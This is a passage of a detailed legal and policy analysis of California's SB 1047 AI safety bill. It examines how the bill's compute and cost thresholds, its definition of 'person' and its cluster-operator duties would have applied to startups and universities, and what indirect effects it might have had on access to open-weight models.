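The Assembly privacy committee then proposed giving the Division real power over the thresholds, and legislators added this to the bill on 20 June. They also moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the Department of Technology. The amended bill required the Division to issue regulations setting the compute thresholds for initial training and for fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Division could not change the $100 million floor.

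The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, gives reasons for both lowering and raising the main threshold. Better training data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of a critical harm, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level. On the other hand, models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless. If models a thousand times larger exist in five years, rigorously testing the smaller ones would make no sense and could overwhelm the Division.

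Staff thought the fine-tuning threshold had "a more serious issue" because a model's behavior can change long before fine-tuning reaches 3×10^25 operations. They expected better evidence to emerge about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe, and they wanted the Division to be able to act on it. Their reasoning pointed toward a lower threshold for fine-tuning.

In his July letter to the two investment firms, Wiener, the bill's author, instead described the new power as a way to keep the bill focused on "only the largest and most powerful models". He mentioned that the Division could change the 10^26 threshold, but not that it could also change the fine-tuning threshold.

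### Andreessen Horowitz's objection

In its letter of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill "imposes no requirements or guardrails on this process". The firm warned that the Division would have "unchecked discretion" and that startups would increasingly come under its jurisdiction.

The firm's footnote cites only the definition of a covered model. The rules for changing the thresholds were in another part of the bill, which would have amended the Government Code. Under the June wording, the updated definition had to:

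- reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards;
- apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms.

The Division also had to consider how much compute developers had used for covered models found reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community. A new five-member Board of Frontier Models, including one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, would have supervised the Division directly. Committee staff proposed the board because the Division would now decide who was subject to the bill and how strictly to enforce it.

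The claim that there were no requirements or guardrails is therefore false, and Wiener had told the firm about the consultation requirement a month earlier. But committee staff overstated the limits on the Division's discretion when they called it "considerably constrained". The criteria set no minimum for either threshold and did not include the size of a developer or the cost of compliance. The Division could have cited the European figure as an international standard to support cutting the main threshold to 10^25, and it had to consider objections but did not have to accept them.

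The firm also wrote that the Division could "otherwise amend" the definition. The June wording slightly supported this reading, because it required the Division to "update the definition" and listed two thresholds the update had to contain, without ruling out other changes. However, the bill still required a model trained from scratch to cost more than $100 million to meet the definition after 2027, and an agency cannot use a regulation to override the law that authorizes it.

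The enrolled text removed that ambiguity by limiting the updates to "both of the following thresholds". It also loosened one of the criteria. The June version had required the thresholds to apply to models that posed "the greatest risk", but the enrolled text required only "significant risk", which would have made a lower threshold somewhat easier to justify.

### What a compute threshold of zero could reach

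The cost requirement is a better answer to the firm's worry about models trained from scratch, because it does not depend on how officials would have read the criteria. To be covered, such a model had to exceed the compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million. Even if the Division had ignored every criterion and lowered the compute threshold to zero, and the board had let it, only models that cost more than $100 million would have been covered.

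*Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, explains that the compute test could exempt some models that would otherwise be covered, "but not the reverse". Lowering the compute threshold could therefore only add models that already cost more than $100 million. The table shows how many operations $100 million buys at several prices, and so which models a threshold of zero would have added.

| Price per chip-hour and type of training | Operations that $100 million buys | Models a threshold of zero would add |
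|---|---|---|
| $2.00, 16-bit | 7.2×10^25 | Those between 7.2×10^25 and 10^26 |
| $2.74, 16-bit | 5.3×10^25 | Those between 5.3×10^25 and 10^26 |
| $3.53, 16-bit | 4.1×10^25 | Those between 4.1×10^25 and 10^26 |
| $2.74, 8-bit | 1.05×10^26 | None |

If the Division had adopted the European figure of 10^25 operations, the compute threshold would have fallen by 90 percent. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, which at $2 per chip-hour with 16-bit training would have taken 7.2×10^25 operations, so the amount of compute a model needed to be covered would have fallen by only 28 percent. In the last row, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, so lowering the compute threshold would have had no effect.

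The models in these ranges are very large. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4×10^25 operations, which would cost about $122 million at $2.74 per chip-hour, so a lower threshold could have covered a model like it. Llama 3.1 405B would have stayed exempt at every price in the table.

Changing the compute threshold would have affected only companies that spent more than $100 million on the computing power for a model, but a startup could have been one of them. A ten-person company that spent $114 million on a training run of 6×10^25 operations would have been exempt under the original threshold, but covered if the Division had lowered the threshold below that number of operations. The Division could also have helped such companies by raising the threshold.

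### Fine-tuning between 20 June and 19 August

The June and July texts, however, set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Only the compute threshold protected a company that fine-tuned a covered model, and from 2027 the Division could have set that threshold much lower.

The next table shows the cheapest fine-tuning run that would have made a company a developer at several possible thresholds, assuming 16-bit training at $2 per chip-hour. Only the first threshold was in the bill.

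| Fine-tuning threshold | Cheapest covered run, 3 July text | Cheapest covered run, enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 operations | $42 million | $42 million |
| 10^24 operations | $1.4 million | Just over $10 million |
| 10^23 operations | $139,000 | Just over $10 million |
| 10^22 operations | $14,000 | Just over $10 million |

Under the July text, a startup that spent $150,000 adapting a covered model to legal work would have become a developer if the threshold had been 10^23 operations. Few companies of that size could easily have carried out a developer's duties.

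The bill set no minimum for the thresholds the Division could choose. Committee staff had noted that roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning can begin to change a model's behavior. For a model with 405 billion weights, the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (2×10^5), or about 4.9×10^17 operations, which costs less than a dollar. A threshold that low would have been absurd, since almost anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have had to file certifications with the Division. But the Division could have chosen from a wide range of thresholds between one dollar and $42 million.

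The criteria offered the company only moderate protection. They directed the Division toward the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms, and a powerful model whose safeguards someone has cheaply removed could well be one of them. Two other limits were firmer. The company had to start from a covered model, and no new threshold could apply before 2027.

For these two months, the fear that a state office might extend the bill to small companies had a basis in the text. In a letter sent during this period, Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and, separately, that the Division could change the thresholds. It did not point out that the two provisions together could bring cheap fine-tuning under the bill.

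The bill's defenders also missed that a regulation could change the compute threshold for fine-tuning. Wiener assured the firms that a company would have to fine-tune with "massive amounts of compute" to have any obligations, which was true only until a regulation changed the amount. Committee staff correctly stressed that the Division could not alter the cost threshold, but the bill set no cost threshold for fine-tuning.

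The $10 million floor, which legislators added to the printed bill on 19 August, removed most of the problem. Even if a state agency had set the compute threshold to zero, a company fine-tuning a covered model would have had to spend more than $10 million on the fine-tuning to count as a developer. The agency could still have extended coverage to runs that cost between $10 million and about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a startup that had raised $50 million could conceivably have paid for one. For startups, this was the most important power over coverage that the agency still had under the final text.

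### The Government Operations Agency and the board

The August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its power over thresholds to the Government Operations Agency. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists the agency's three duties as changing the compute thresholds, issuing binding audit rules and issuing voluntary safety guidance. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, whereas the February text would have required many of them to implement it.

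The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with AI expertise, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of its choice. No seat was reserved for startups. Members could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. This would have excluded anyone with shares in a covered developer, but not necessarily the founder of a small, uncovered company.

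In the June text, the board's role was to supervise the Division. Under the enrolled text, no regulation could take effect until the board approved it, so the board could have blocked an increase in a threshold as well as a cut.

If the agency adopted no regulation by 1 January 2027, the original thresholds of 10^26 and 3×10^25 operations would have stayed in force until it did. At $2 per chip-hour, a company that spent $15 million fine-tuning a covered model would have used about 1.1×10^25 operations, which left it exempt under the original fine-tuning threshold. If the agency had proposed lowering that threshold to 10^24 operations, the company would have become a developer only if the board approved the change.

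The enrolled text does not specify which threshold applies to a training run that begins before a new regulation and ends after it. This could have caused trouble for a large laboratory mid-run, but not for a company below the cost floors.

Giving an agency this kind of power was not unusual. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, compares it to the Commerce Department's discretion to adjust the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The agency could not change the dollar threshold, which the blog describes as designed to exclude models developed by small companies.

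### Changes by the legislature, and SB 53

Legislators could have changed the dollar figures with a new law. Committee staff wrote that the $100 million floor might need such a change if 10^26 operations came to cost less than that and models of that size proved broadly capable of causing critical harms.

It was therefore reasonable to predict in 2024 that California might one day lower the floor. But both houses would have had to pass another bill and send it to the governor, and startups could have fought that bill as they fought this one. The legislature can propose new duties for startups with or without SB 1047, so the prediction is poor evidence that SB 1047 would have covered them.

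Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing that power among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations to the legislature are due by 1 January 2027.

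The lack of an agency power to lower the compute threshold matters more to small developers under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047. SB 53 has no cost floor, so if an agency could lower the threshold to 10^24 operations, a company that spent about $1.4 million training a general-purpose model could become subject to the law's lighter duties. The revenue test would still exempt it from the heavier ones. Under SB 1047, the cost floor would have kept that company exempt.

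## Whether academic researchers were covered

Universities also train and fine-tune models, and SB 1047 had no exemption for them. Academics wrote some of the best-known letters against the bill in the summer of 2024, but few of their objections were about having a developer's duties themselves.

### What the academics claimed

Fei-Fei Li's article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, appeared on 6 August 2024, when the 3 July version of the bill was current. Li (2024) named academia among the groups the bill would hurt most, but she also wrote that "academic AI models fall beneath this threshold" today. She predicted that the bill would cover universities directly if the country rebalanced investment between private and public sector AI. She also argued that students need open-weight models to study, which concerns an indirect effect of the bill.

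Li described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million. The July text required both for a model trained from scratch, so a university laboratory training one could have come under the bill only with a far bigger budget, not through cheaper computing. Li did predict a bigger budget.

She missed a stronger argument. When her article appeared, the bill would have let a state office eventually extend its coverage to a laboratory that used a modest grant to fine-tune a covered model. Legislators ruled this out 13 days later by adding the $10 million floor.

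A second group of academics signed a statement against the bill that week. According to an August 2024 article by CalChamber, the signers were faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses, and postdoctoral researchers and students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. They objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, that forecasts of AI risk were unscientific, and that the "near-term carve outs for open-weight models" were insufficient. None of their objections was that they would have to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor. The last objection suggests that they thought the models they were using were exempt for now, but doubted that the exemption would last.

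The quotations are more useful than the article's own account of the bill. The article described a requirement that developers make a "positive safety determination" before training, but legislators had renamed that requirement in April and abolished it in June.

Researchers at Caltech also wrote a letter opposing the bill. Brookings quotes their phrase "virtually impossible" in discussing the complaint that developers would have to guarantee their models against catastrophic misuse. The complaint overstated the standard, which was then "reasonable assurance". It is also about how hard it would be for covered developers to comply, so it does not show that Caltech would have been covered.

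Academics disagreed about the bill. On 7 August, the day after Li's article, four professors wrote to California's leaders in strong support of it. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. TIME reported that they rejected the idea that the bill would hamper innovation, partly because it applied only to the largest models.

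### The replies from Marcus and Bengio

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, answered Li in an open letter. He wrote that she had not made clear that many of the bill's requirements applied only to training runs costing $100 million or more, and that companies able to afford one were "not exactly 'little-tech.'" He also wrote that developers would not have to predict every use of a model, because the bill required only reasonable safeguards against specific disasters.

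Marcus gave a good answer about small companies but hardly dealt with universities. He mentioned academia when he summarized Li's complaint, then replied only about companies. He did not mention that she had already conceded that academic models were below the threshold, or answer her prediction about future funding.

Yoshua Bengio (2024), a professor at the University of Montreal, replied in Fortune on 15 August with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. A note beneath the article discloses that Wiener's office helped to arrange it. Bengio wrote that the bill would not hold back innovation at startups and small firms because it covered only models with training costs above $100 million. His premise leaves out the separate threshold for fine-tuning. His conclusion also does not follow from it, because a law can affect those who have no duties under it, such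 as a laboratory that depends on another developer's open-weight model.

Both men also answered Li's warning about a "kill switch". They said that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models under its control, so a copy that a student had downloaded would be safe. Legislators probably intended this, but the July wording was less clear. The shutdown requirement applied to derivatives, including unmodified copies, only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings therefore hesitated to call Li's reading a misrepresentation. The August amendments extended the limit to covered models. On either reading, the model's developer, not the student, had to build the shutdown capability.

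### Public and private universities

A developer had to be a "person". The California Legislature defined that word by listing private bodies, such as firms, partnerships, corporations and associations, and ended the list with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The text attached to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the bill already had this wording in June.

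Stanford, Caltech and the University of Southern California are private, so they were persons under this definition. Any of them that trained a large enough model would have had the same duties as a company.

A public university was probably not a "person" under the bill. The definition of "person" is a list that ends with other nongovernmental organizations. The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too, and a state university is part of the government. But the list includes corporations, and the University of California's *Bylaw 12. Composition and Powers* describes the university as a public trust administered by a corporation, "The Regents of the University of California". A lawyer could argue that this corporation is a person whatever the end of the list implies, and could add that the bill told courts to interpret it liberally.

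No court ever interpreted SB 1047, but California courts have decided who counts as a "person" under the state's False Claims Act, which lets people sue those who defraud the government. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the Supreme Court of California ruled that public school districts were not "persons" under that law. In *Prince v. Wagner* (2025), the California Court of Appeal ruled the same for county bodies because they were governmental, and it also excluded a county employee acting in his official capacity. By analogy, a Berkeley professor who trained a model as part of her job would not be a "person" under SB 1047, even though the bill's definition includes individuals.

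These rulings concern another statute, so they are only a guide. But SB 1047 includes the word "nongovernmental" in its definition, which makes the case for excluding public universities fairly strong. The University of California could also have cited the state constitution, which gives it broad powers to govern itself, though courts have allowed the legislature to apply general public safety laws to it. The bill probably excluded the University of California, but this is not certain. The exclusion is somewhat more certain for the California State University, which is not run by a corporation as the University of California is.

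The exclusion would not have applied to every organization connected with a public university. In *Wells*, the court held that charter schools and the organizations operating them were persons, even though state law treats the schools as part of the public school system. A private nonprofit set up by a public university to train models might have been a person for the same reason. So might the company that runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a limited liability company in which the University of California is a partner.

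Most of the campuses represented in the opposition statement therefore probably had two separate reasons not to worry about direct coverage: the thresholds and the definition of a person. The signers at Stanford and the University of Southern California had only the thresholds.

### How far university training falls below the triggers

Private universities could do a great deal of AI research without reaching the thresholds. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes a Washington Post report from March 2024 that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 GPUs, the specialized chips used for AI, for all its work. Meta was aiming for 350,000, or about 5,100 times as many. That ratio exaggerates the gap between Stanford and Meta because it compares one research group with an entire company, but the group's GPU count can be compared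 directly with the bill's thresholds.

Even if all 68 chips were H100s, a generous assumption, and ran nonstop at 40 percent efficiency, they would need about 116 years to perform 10^26 operations. If the group spent a year fine-tuning one covered model on them, it would perform about 8.6×10^23 operations, one thirty-fifth of the fine-tuning threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, that year of computing would cost $1.2 million, well below the $10 million floor.

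Stanford has since opened a larger shared cluster, Marlowe, with 248 H100s. The table compares a full year of computing on each of these systems with two of the largest openly documented training runs outside industry, Olmo 3 Think 32B from the Allen Institute for AI and Apertus 70B. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained its 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13), or about 6.3×10^24, operations.

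| Computing power used for one model | Operations | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Compute threshold ÷ operations | Cost floor ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 H100s for a year | 8.6×10^23 | $1.2 million | 116 | 84 |
| Stanford's Marlowe for a year | 3.1×10^24 | $4.3 million | 32 | 23 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1.2×10^24 | $1.7 million | 83 | 60 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3×10^24 | $8.8 million | 16 | 11 |

The costs assume 16-bit training. (The earlier estimate of a little over $2 million for Olmo used DeepSeek's price per operation.) Even at $3.53 per chip-hour, the highest average in the price table above, training Apertus would cost about $15 million.

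Apertus is the most demanding comparison because two national universities and a supercomputing center worked on it together. A successor could use ten times as much compute and still fall below both the compute and cost thresholds. Lowering the compute threshold would also have mattered little to universities. If California's agency had reduced it to 10^24 operations, Apertus would have exceeded it sixfold, but the training run would still have cost less than a tenth of the cost threshold.

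Universities had also fallen well behind companies in producing significant machine learning models. The Post article cites a Stanford report that counted 32 from industry in 2022 and three from academics. Academics had produced most such models until 2014. Li told the newspaper that the public sector was "significantly lagging" in resources and talent, which is consistent with her concession in August.

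Her prediction that better funding would bring academia under the bill could therefore have come true, but it was unlikely to. A university would have had to spend more than eleven times the cost of Apertus on one model. Public universities might not have been covered however much funding they received, because they were probably not "persons" under the bill.

The forecast would have been easier to defend under the spring texts, because their performance clause might have covered a private university that trained an inexpensive model. Legislators removed that clause two months before Li wrote.

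### University computing clusters

A university could also have had duties as the operator of a computing cluster. These duties had no minimum cost threshold, but they applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

Marlowe reaches about 2.5×10^17 operations per second, or one four-hundredth of the limit. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer where researchers trained Apertus, has more than 10,000 chips of the same generation as Marlowe's and reaches about a tenth of the limit.

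The definition does not specify how precise the arithmetic must be, and 50,000 H100s would reach the limit in 8-bit arithmetic. Precision makes a bigger difference with newer chips. The University of Texas at Austin planned its Horizon supercomputer with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It would reach about a tenth of the limit in 16-bit arithmetic, but up to 80 percent of the limit, or 8×10^19 operations per second, in 4-bit arithmetic by Nvidia's peak figure.

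Horizon is in Texas and belongs to a public university, so California's rule would probably not have applied to it. But a private Californian university with a similar machine might have come close to the limit within a few years. The Government Operations Agency could not have raised that limit, because its power to change thresholds did not extend to the definition of a cluster. Running a large cluster was the most plausible way for an academic institution to come under a duty in SB 1047.

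The duty itself was much lighter than a developer's, and arose only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing power;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- keep records for seven years;
- be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

The maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, up to $10 million for related violations. A university whose users ran hundreds of small jobs would have had to write the policies, but would rarely if ever have had to collect anything under them. It is unclear whether members of a university would have counted as its "customers" when they used its cluster for free.

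This rule would rarely have affected researchers who rented computing time elsewhere. A commercial provider would have had to ask for their details only if they used enough compute to train a covered model, which very few grants could pay for.

### CalCompute

SB 1047 also contained a plan to give academics more computing power. In June 2024, Wiener told the Assembly committee that CalCompute, a public cluster, would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. The June text assigned the project to the Department of Technology, and Wiener agreed to work on moving it into California's university system.

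The enrolled text would have created a 14-member consortium to write a framework for the CalCompute cluster by 1 January 2026, but it would not have built the cluster. The members would have come from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations, public interest groups and others. They would have had to estimate costs, suggest funding sources, recommend who should get access, and make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California. The work would have begun only if a state budget provided money for it. Brookings lists "a public AI-training cluster for startups and academics" among the bill's provisions, which makes the cluster sound much closer to existing than it was.

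Free access to CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, would not have exempted anyone from the bill. A Stanford laboratory that used it to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to value the computing time at market prices, and would have counted as a developer if the total exceeded $100 million. A public cluster serving many users would have been unlikely to give one laboratory that much computing time. If the University of California had operated the cluster, the rules for operators probably would not have applied to it either, because they too covered only "persons", a term that probably did not include the university.

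Wiener revived the CalCompute plan in SB 53. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2025 kept the consortium and the preference for the University of California, moved the report deadline to 1 January 2027, and again made the plan depend on funding. Newsom signed SB 53 with CalCompute still in it.

### Models trained with a company or government

A university could most easily have reached the thresholds with a partner. Suppose a company gave Stanford $150 million worth of computing time, and Stanford's researchers used it to train a model with 1.08×10^26 operations. Stanford would have been the developer even though it paid nothing, because the bill defined a developer as the person that "performs the initial training". The company would also have been a developer if its engineers had helped run the training. If it had only supplied the machines, it might have had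 an operator's duties.

The result is less clear if Berkeley replaces Stanford. If the company's engineers took part in the training, the company would have been a developer, because working with a public body would not have exempted it. But if Berkeley's staff did all the training and Berkeley did not count as a person under the bill, the model might have had no developer. A court might have resisted that result, because the model would have been just as dangerous. The phrase "group of persons acting in concert" would not clearly have covered Berkeley, since each member of the group would still have had to be a person.

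Federal funding alone would not have exempted a university. However, a developer's duties would not have applied to a product or service to the extent that they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a federal contract had barred Stanford from publishing anything about a model, Stanford would not have had to publish the model's safety protocol for that work. Any use outside the contract, such as releasing the model to the public, would still have been subject to the bill.

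One project shows how large such a partnership would have to be. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million in support for the Allen Institute for AI, a private nonprofit working with several universities on open models for science. The total is above $100 million, but it covers five years and more than one model. At $2 per chip-hour, all of it would buy about 1.1×10^26 operations, so the institute could have exceeded the compute threshold only by spending more than 90 percent of the support on a single training run.

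The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research. In the example above, SB 1047 would have covered Stanford, but the New York bill would have exempted it if the project was academic. The exemption does not mention independent nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI, and a university that sold access to its model could not easily have relied on the exemption. If a developer transferred all its rights in a model to a company, the company would have taken on a large developer's duties.

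## Effects on startups and academics that were not covered

SB 1047 could still have hurt startups and university laboratories that had no duties under it, because many of them work with models that only a rich company can afford to train. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made this argument in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that small companies have advanced models because bigger companies release them. She argued that SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse, and that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models".

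This argument does not depend on a startup spending $100 million, so pointing to the thresholds does not refute it. A day earlier, Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, had agreed with Wiener that the bill would apply to very few developers if it were in force then. But it replied that his view "disregards the broader (dis)incentives" the bill would create.

Startups would have lost access to a model if its developer would have published it without the law but withheld it under the law. The effect on startups would also have depended on what they could have used instead.

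### Would developers have withheld open-weight models?

Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause a critical harm. This duty is harder to meet for an open-weight model, because once a developer has published the weights, it cannot watch for misuse of the copies, block their users or withdraw them, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

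The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to someone else in exchange for access to its products. This would have protected startups from taking on a large company's liability by accepting a license, but it would also have removed one way for a developer to limit its own risk when publishing a model.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a business coalition sent to legislators on 23 August, gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-model groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, compared the developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They warned that the bill would harm researchers, academics and small businesses that depend on open models.

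Wiener mainly replied that developers already faced this risk. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he pointed out that anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer under existing law, while only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that "reasonable care", the standard in the final bill, is the ordinary standard in negligence law.

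Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users usually limit negligence claims. But the California decision it quoted concerns claims for purely economic loss. SB 1047 dealt largely with deaths, injuries and physical damage, and most victims would have had no contract with the developer. The firm was more convincing when it said that negligence law did not require a written protocol or annual audits, or impose penalties tied to the cost of training.

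Wiener also understated the state's powers. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but the bill's text at the time also allowed action over an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled text limited the largest civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, but not injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something.

The Chamber of Commerce exaggerated in the other direction. It compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" for any dangerous car built around their engine. By 23 August, the bill required reasonable care and covered only harms that the developer's own conduct had caused or materially enabled. A developer that tested its model sensibly would have had a defense. Still, according to the supporters' summary, judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened without what the developer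 did, and someone who published the only model capable of helping with an attack could fail that test.

The bill therefore gave large developers some additional reason to keep their weights private. Its text cannot show how many would have done so.

### Which models startups and researchers might have lost

The bill put only covered models at risk. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, acknowledged in a statement opposing the bill that nobody had openly released a model trained with 10^26 operations, but it feared for later models. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes the group's complaint that the bill "seems intended to freeze open source AI development" at the 2024 level.

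That article appeared on 19 August, but the AI Alliance had first raised its concerns in May. The quoted statement describes a bill that covers models trained with 10^26 operations "or similar performance", so the complaint applies to the spring versions of the bill. After legislators deleted the performance clause, an open model could surpass the 2024 standard and stay exempt.

DeepSeek-V3, Olmo 3 Think 32B and Apertus 70B are open-weight models trained with less than a tenth of the compute in SB 1047's threshold. A startup that needed a capable model to adapt to legal or medical work could have used one of them even if every covered model had stayed private. Its loss would have been the difference in capability between the best exempt open model and the best covered model that a developer would otherwise have released.

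Some academics would have found substitutes less useful. The R Street Institute argued in its June letter that open models are essential for safety research and for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its outputs. A researcher studying the inner workings of the largest models cannot assume that results from a smaller one carry over.

Some small companies felt strongly that they depended on open-source AI. In a comment on a September *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill, Cole Roberts, who runs a healthcare company called Tulip Trials, wrote that it could not do its work without open-source AI and that the bill "kills that opportunity for us". Roberts knows what the company uses, so the comment is good evidence that it relied on open-source AI. The claim about the bill's effect is a prediction about other companies, and the bill would not have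 withdrawn any model that Tulip Trials had already downloaded.

### Restrictions on fine-tuning

A developer could also have kept offering a model but limited what customers could do with it. Many companies fine-tune a model through a service that its developer runs. The enrolled text required developers to take reasonable precautions against "unsafe post-training modifications" of any model or derivative they controlled. A cautious developer might have screened customers' training data or closed the service.

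Engine argued that open models are so valuable to startups because fine-tuning lets them skip the expensive part of development and concentrate on their own product. In the summer of 2024, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener had promised to clarify that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had fine-tuned substantially. The fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations did this, but few startups could have reached it. The original developer would therefore still have had to plan for nearly all startups' changes and would have had a reason to restrict those changes.

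### Could a startup have lost its model to a shutdown?

Lofgren also argued that nobody would build a product on a model if the developer "could pull the plug at any time". In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August that a developer only had to be able to shut down models in its possession. He said the bill was clear on this point, but its July wording was not. An earlier version had been clearer about open models. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a June amendment that excluded models available under a license open to everyone.

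The August wording protected people who had downloaded a copy of a model, but not startups that paid for access to a model on the developer's own computers. Those startups are the better example for Lofgren's argument. A developer that hosts its own model can already switch it off at any time, but the bill required the developer to be ready to do so and allowed a court to order it.

Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups "may suddenly lose access" if the Attorney General ordered a shutdown, but the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court first. According to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of the bill let a court order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled text names neither remedy but allows injunctions and "any other relief that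 the court deems appropriate", which could include both.

The bill included few protections for customers in that position. It required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but did not mention other businesses. Customers would have had some warning, because each developer had to describe in its safety protocol when it would shut a model down, and publish a redacted version of the protocol.

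A startup could have reduced this risk by arranging a second supplier or keeping an open-weight model as a backup. Open-weight models would have been weaker backups if developers had stopped publishing their best models, so the two effects could have made each other worse.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

The Chamber of Commerce objected that operators of computing clusters would have to collect personal data from prospective customers and guess their intentions. It predicted that customers would move to cloud providers outside the United States.

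The bill limited these checks to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. A startup that rented $3 million of computing time for a training run would have fallen far short. But the trigger depended on how much compute a customer used, whether or not it trained anything, and the bill did not say over what period to count it, so a company could conceivably have reached the trigger by serving a popular chatbot. If compute sufficient to create a covered model by fine-tuning counts, the threshold would have been 3×10^25 operations, or about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company that spent $1.5 million a month would have reached it in 28 months.

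A cloud provider probably already knows most of the required details about any customer who spends that much. The provider could also have asked for corporate contact details instead of information about a particular person, which makes the Chamber's privacy objection weaker for corporate customers.

A less obvious burden was that the operator had to be able to shut down any resources such a customer used "to train or operate models". The June version, as committee staff summarized it, applied this only to resources used to train a covered model, but the final wording could have affected a company that had never trained one.

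### Compliance costs and prices

Large developers might have passed the cost of audits, tests and lawyers on to their customers. NetChoice (2024), an industry group, predicted "burdensome compliance costs" in a joint letter with Engine and six other organizations. NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, told Newsom in September that high compliance costs and liability would harm the "entire AI ecosystem". Neither letter contains an estimate. They are also not entirely independent evidence, because whole passages of the NVCA letter match the Chamber's August alert almost word for word.

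If a developer spent $10 million a year on compliance for a model that earned $1 billion a year, and passed the full cost on to customers, prices would rise by 1 percent. A startup that paid $200,000 a year for access would pay $2,000 more. These figures are invented, and a developer with lower sales would have to raise prices more to recover the same cost. Wiener argued that the added expense would be modest because the largest laboratories had already promised to test their models.

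Engine made a better argument about prices. Startups benefit when several developers compete on cost and quality, and a law that discouraged one of them from training large models could raise prices by more than the cost of compliance. Part of Engine's explanation was out of date, because in its letter it objected to a "safety determination" before training, which legislators had removed from the bill in June. Developers would still have had to write a safety protocol before training, so part of the objection still applied.

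The June version of the bill, but not the enrolled text, would have required developers who sold access to a covered model, and operators of computing clusters, to publish uniform prices. Operators could still have given discounts to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers. Startups were not on that list, so the rule might have threatened the free or discounted computing time that cloud companies often give them. It might also have helped startups by stopping larger customers from negotiating better terms.

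### Evidence from open-weight releases since 2024

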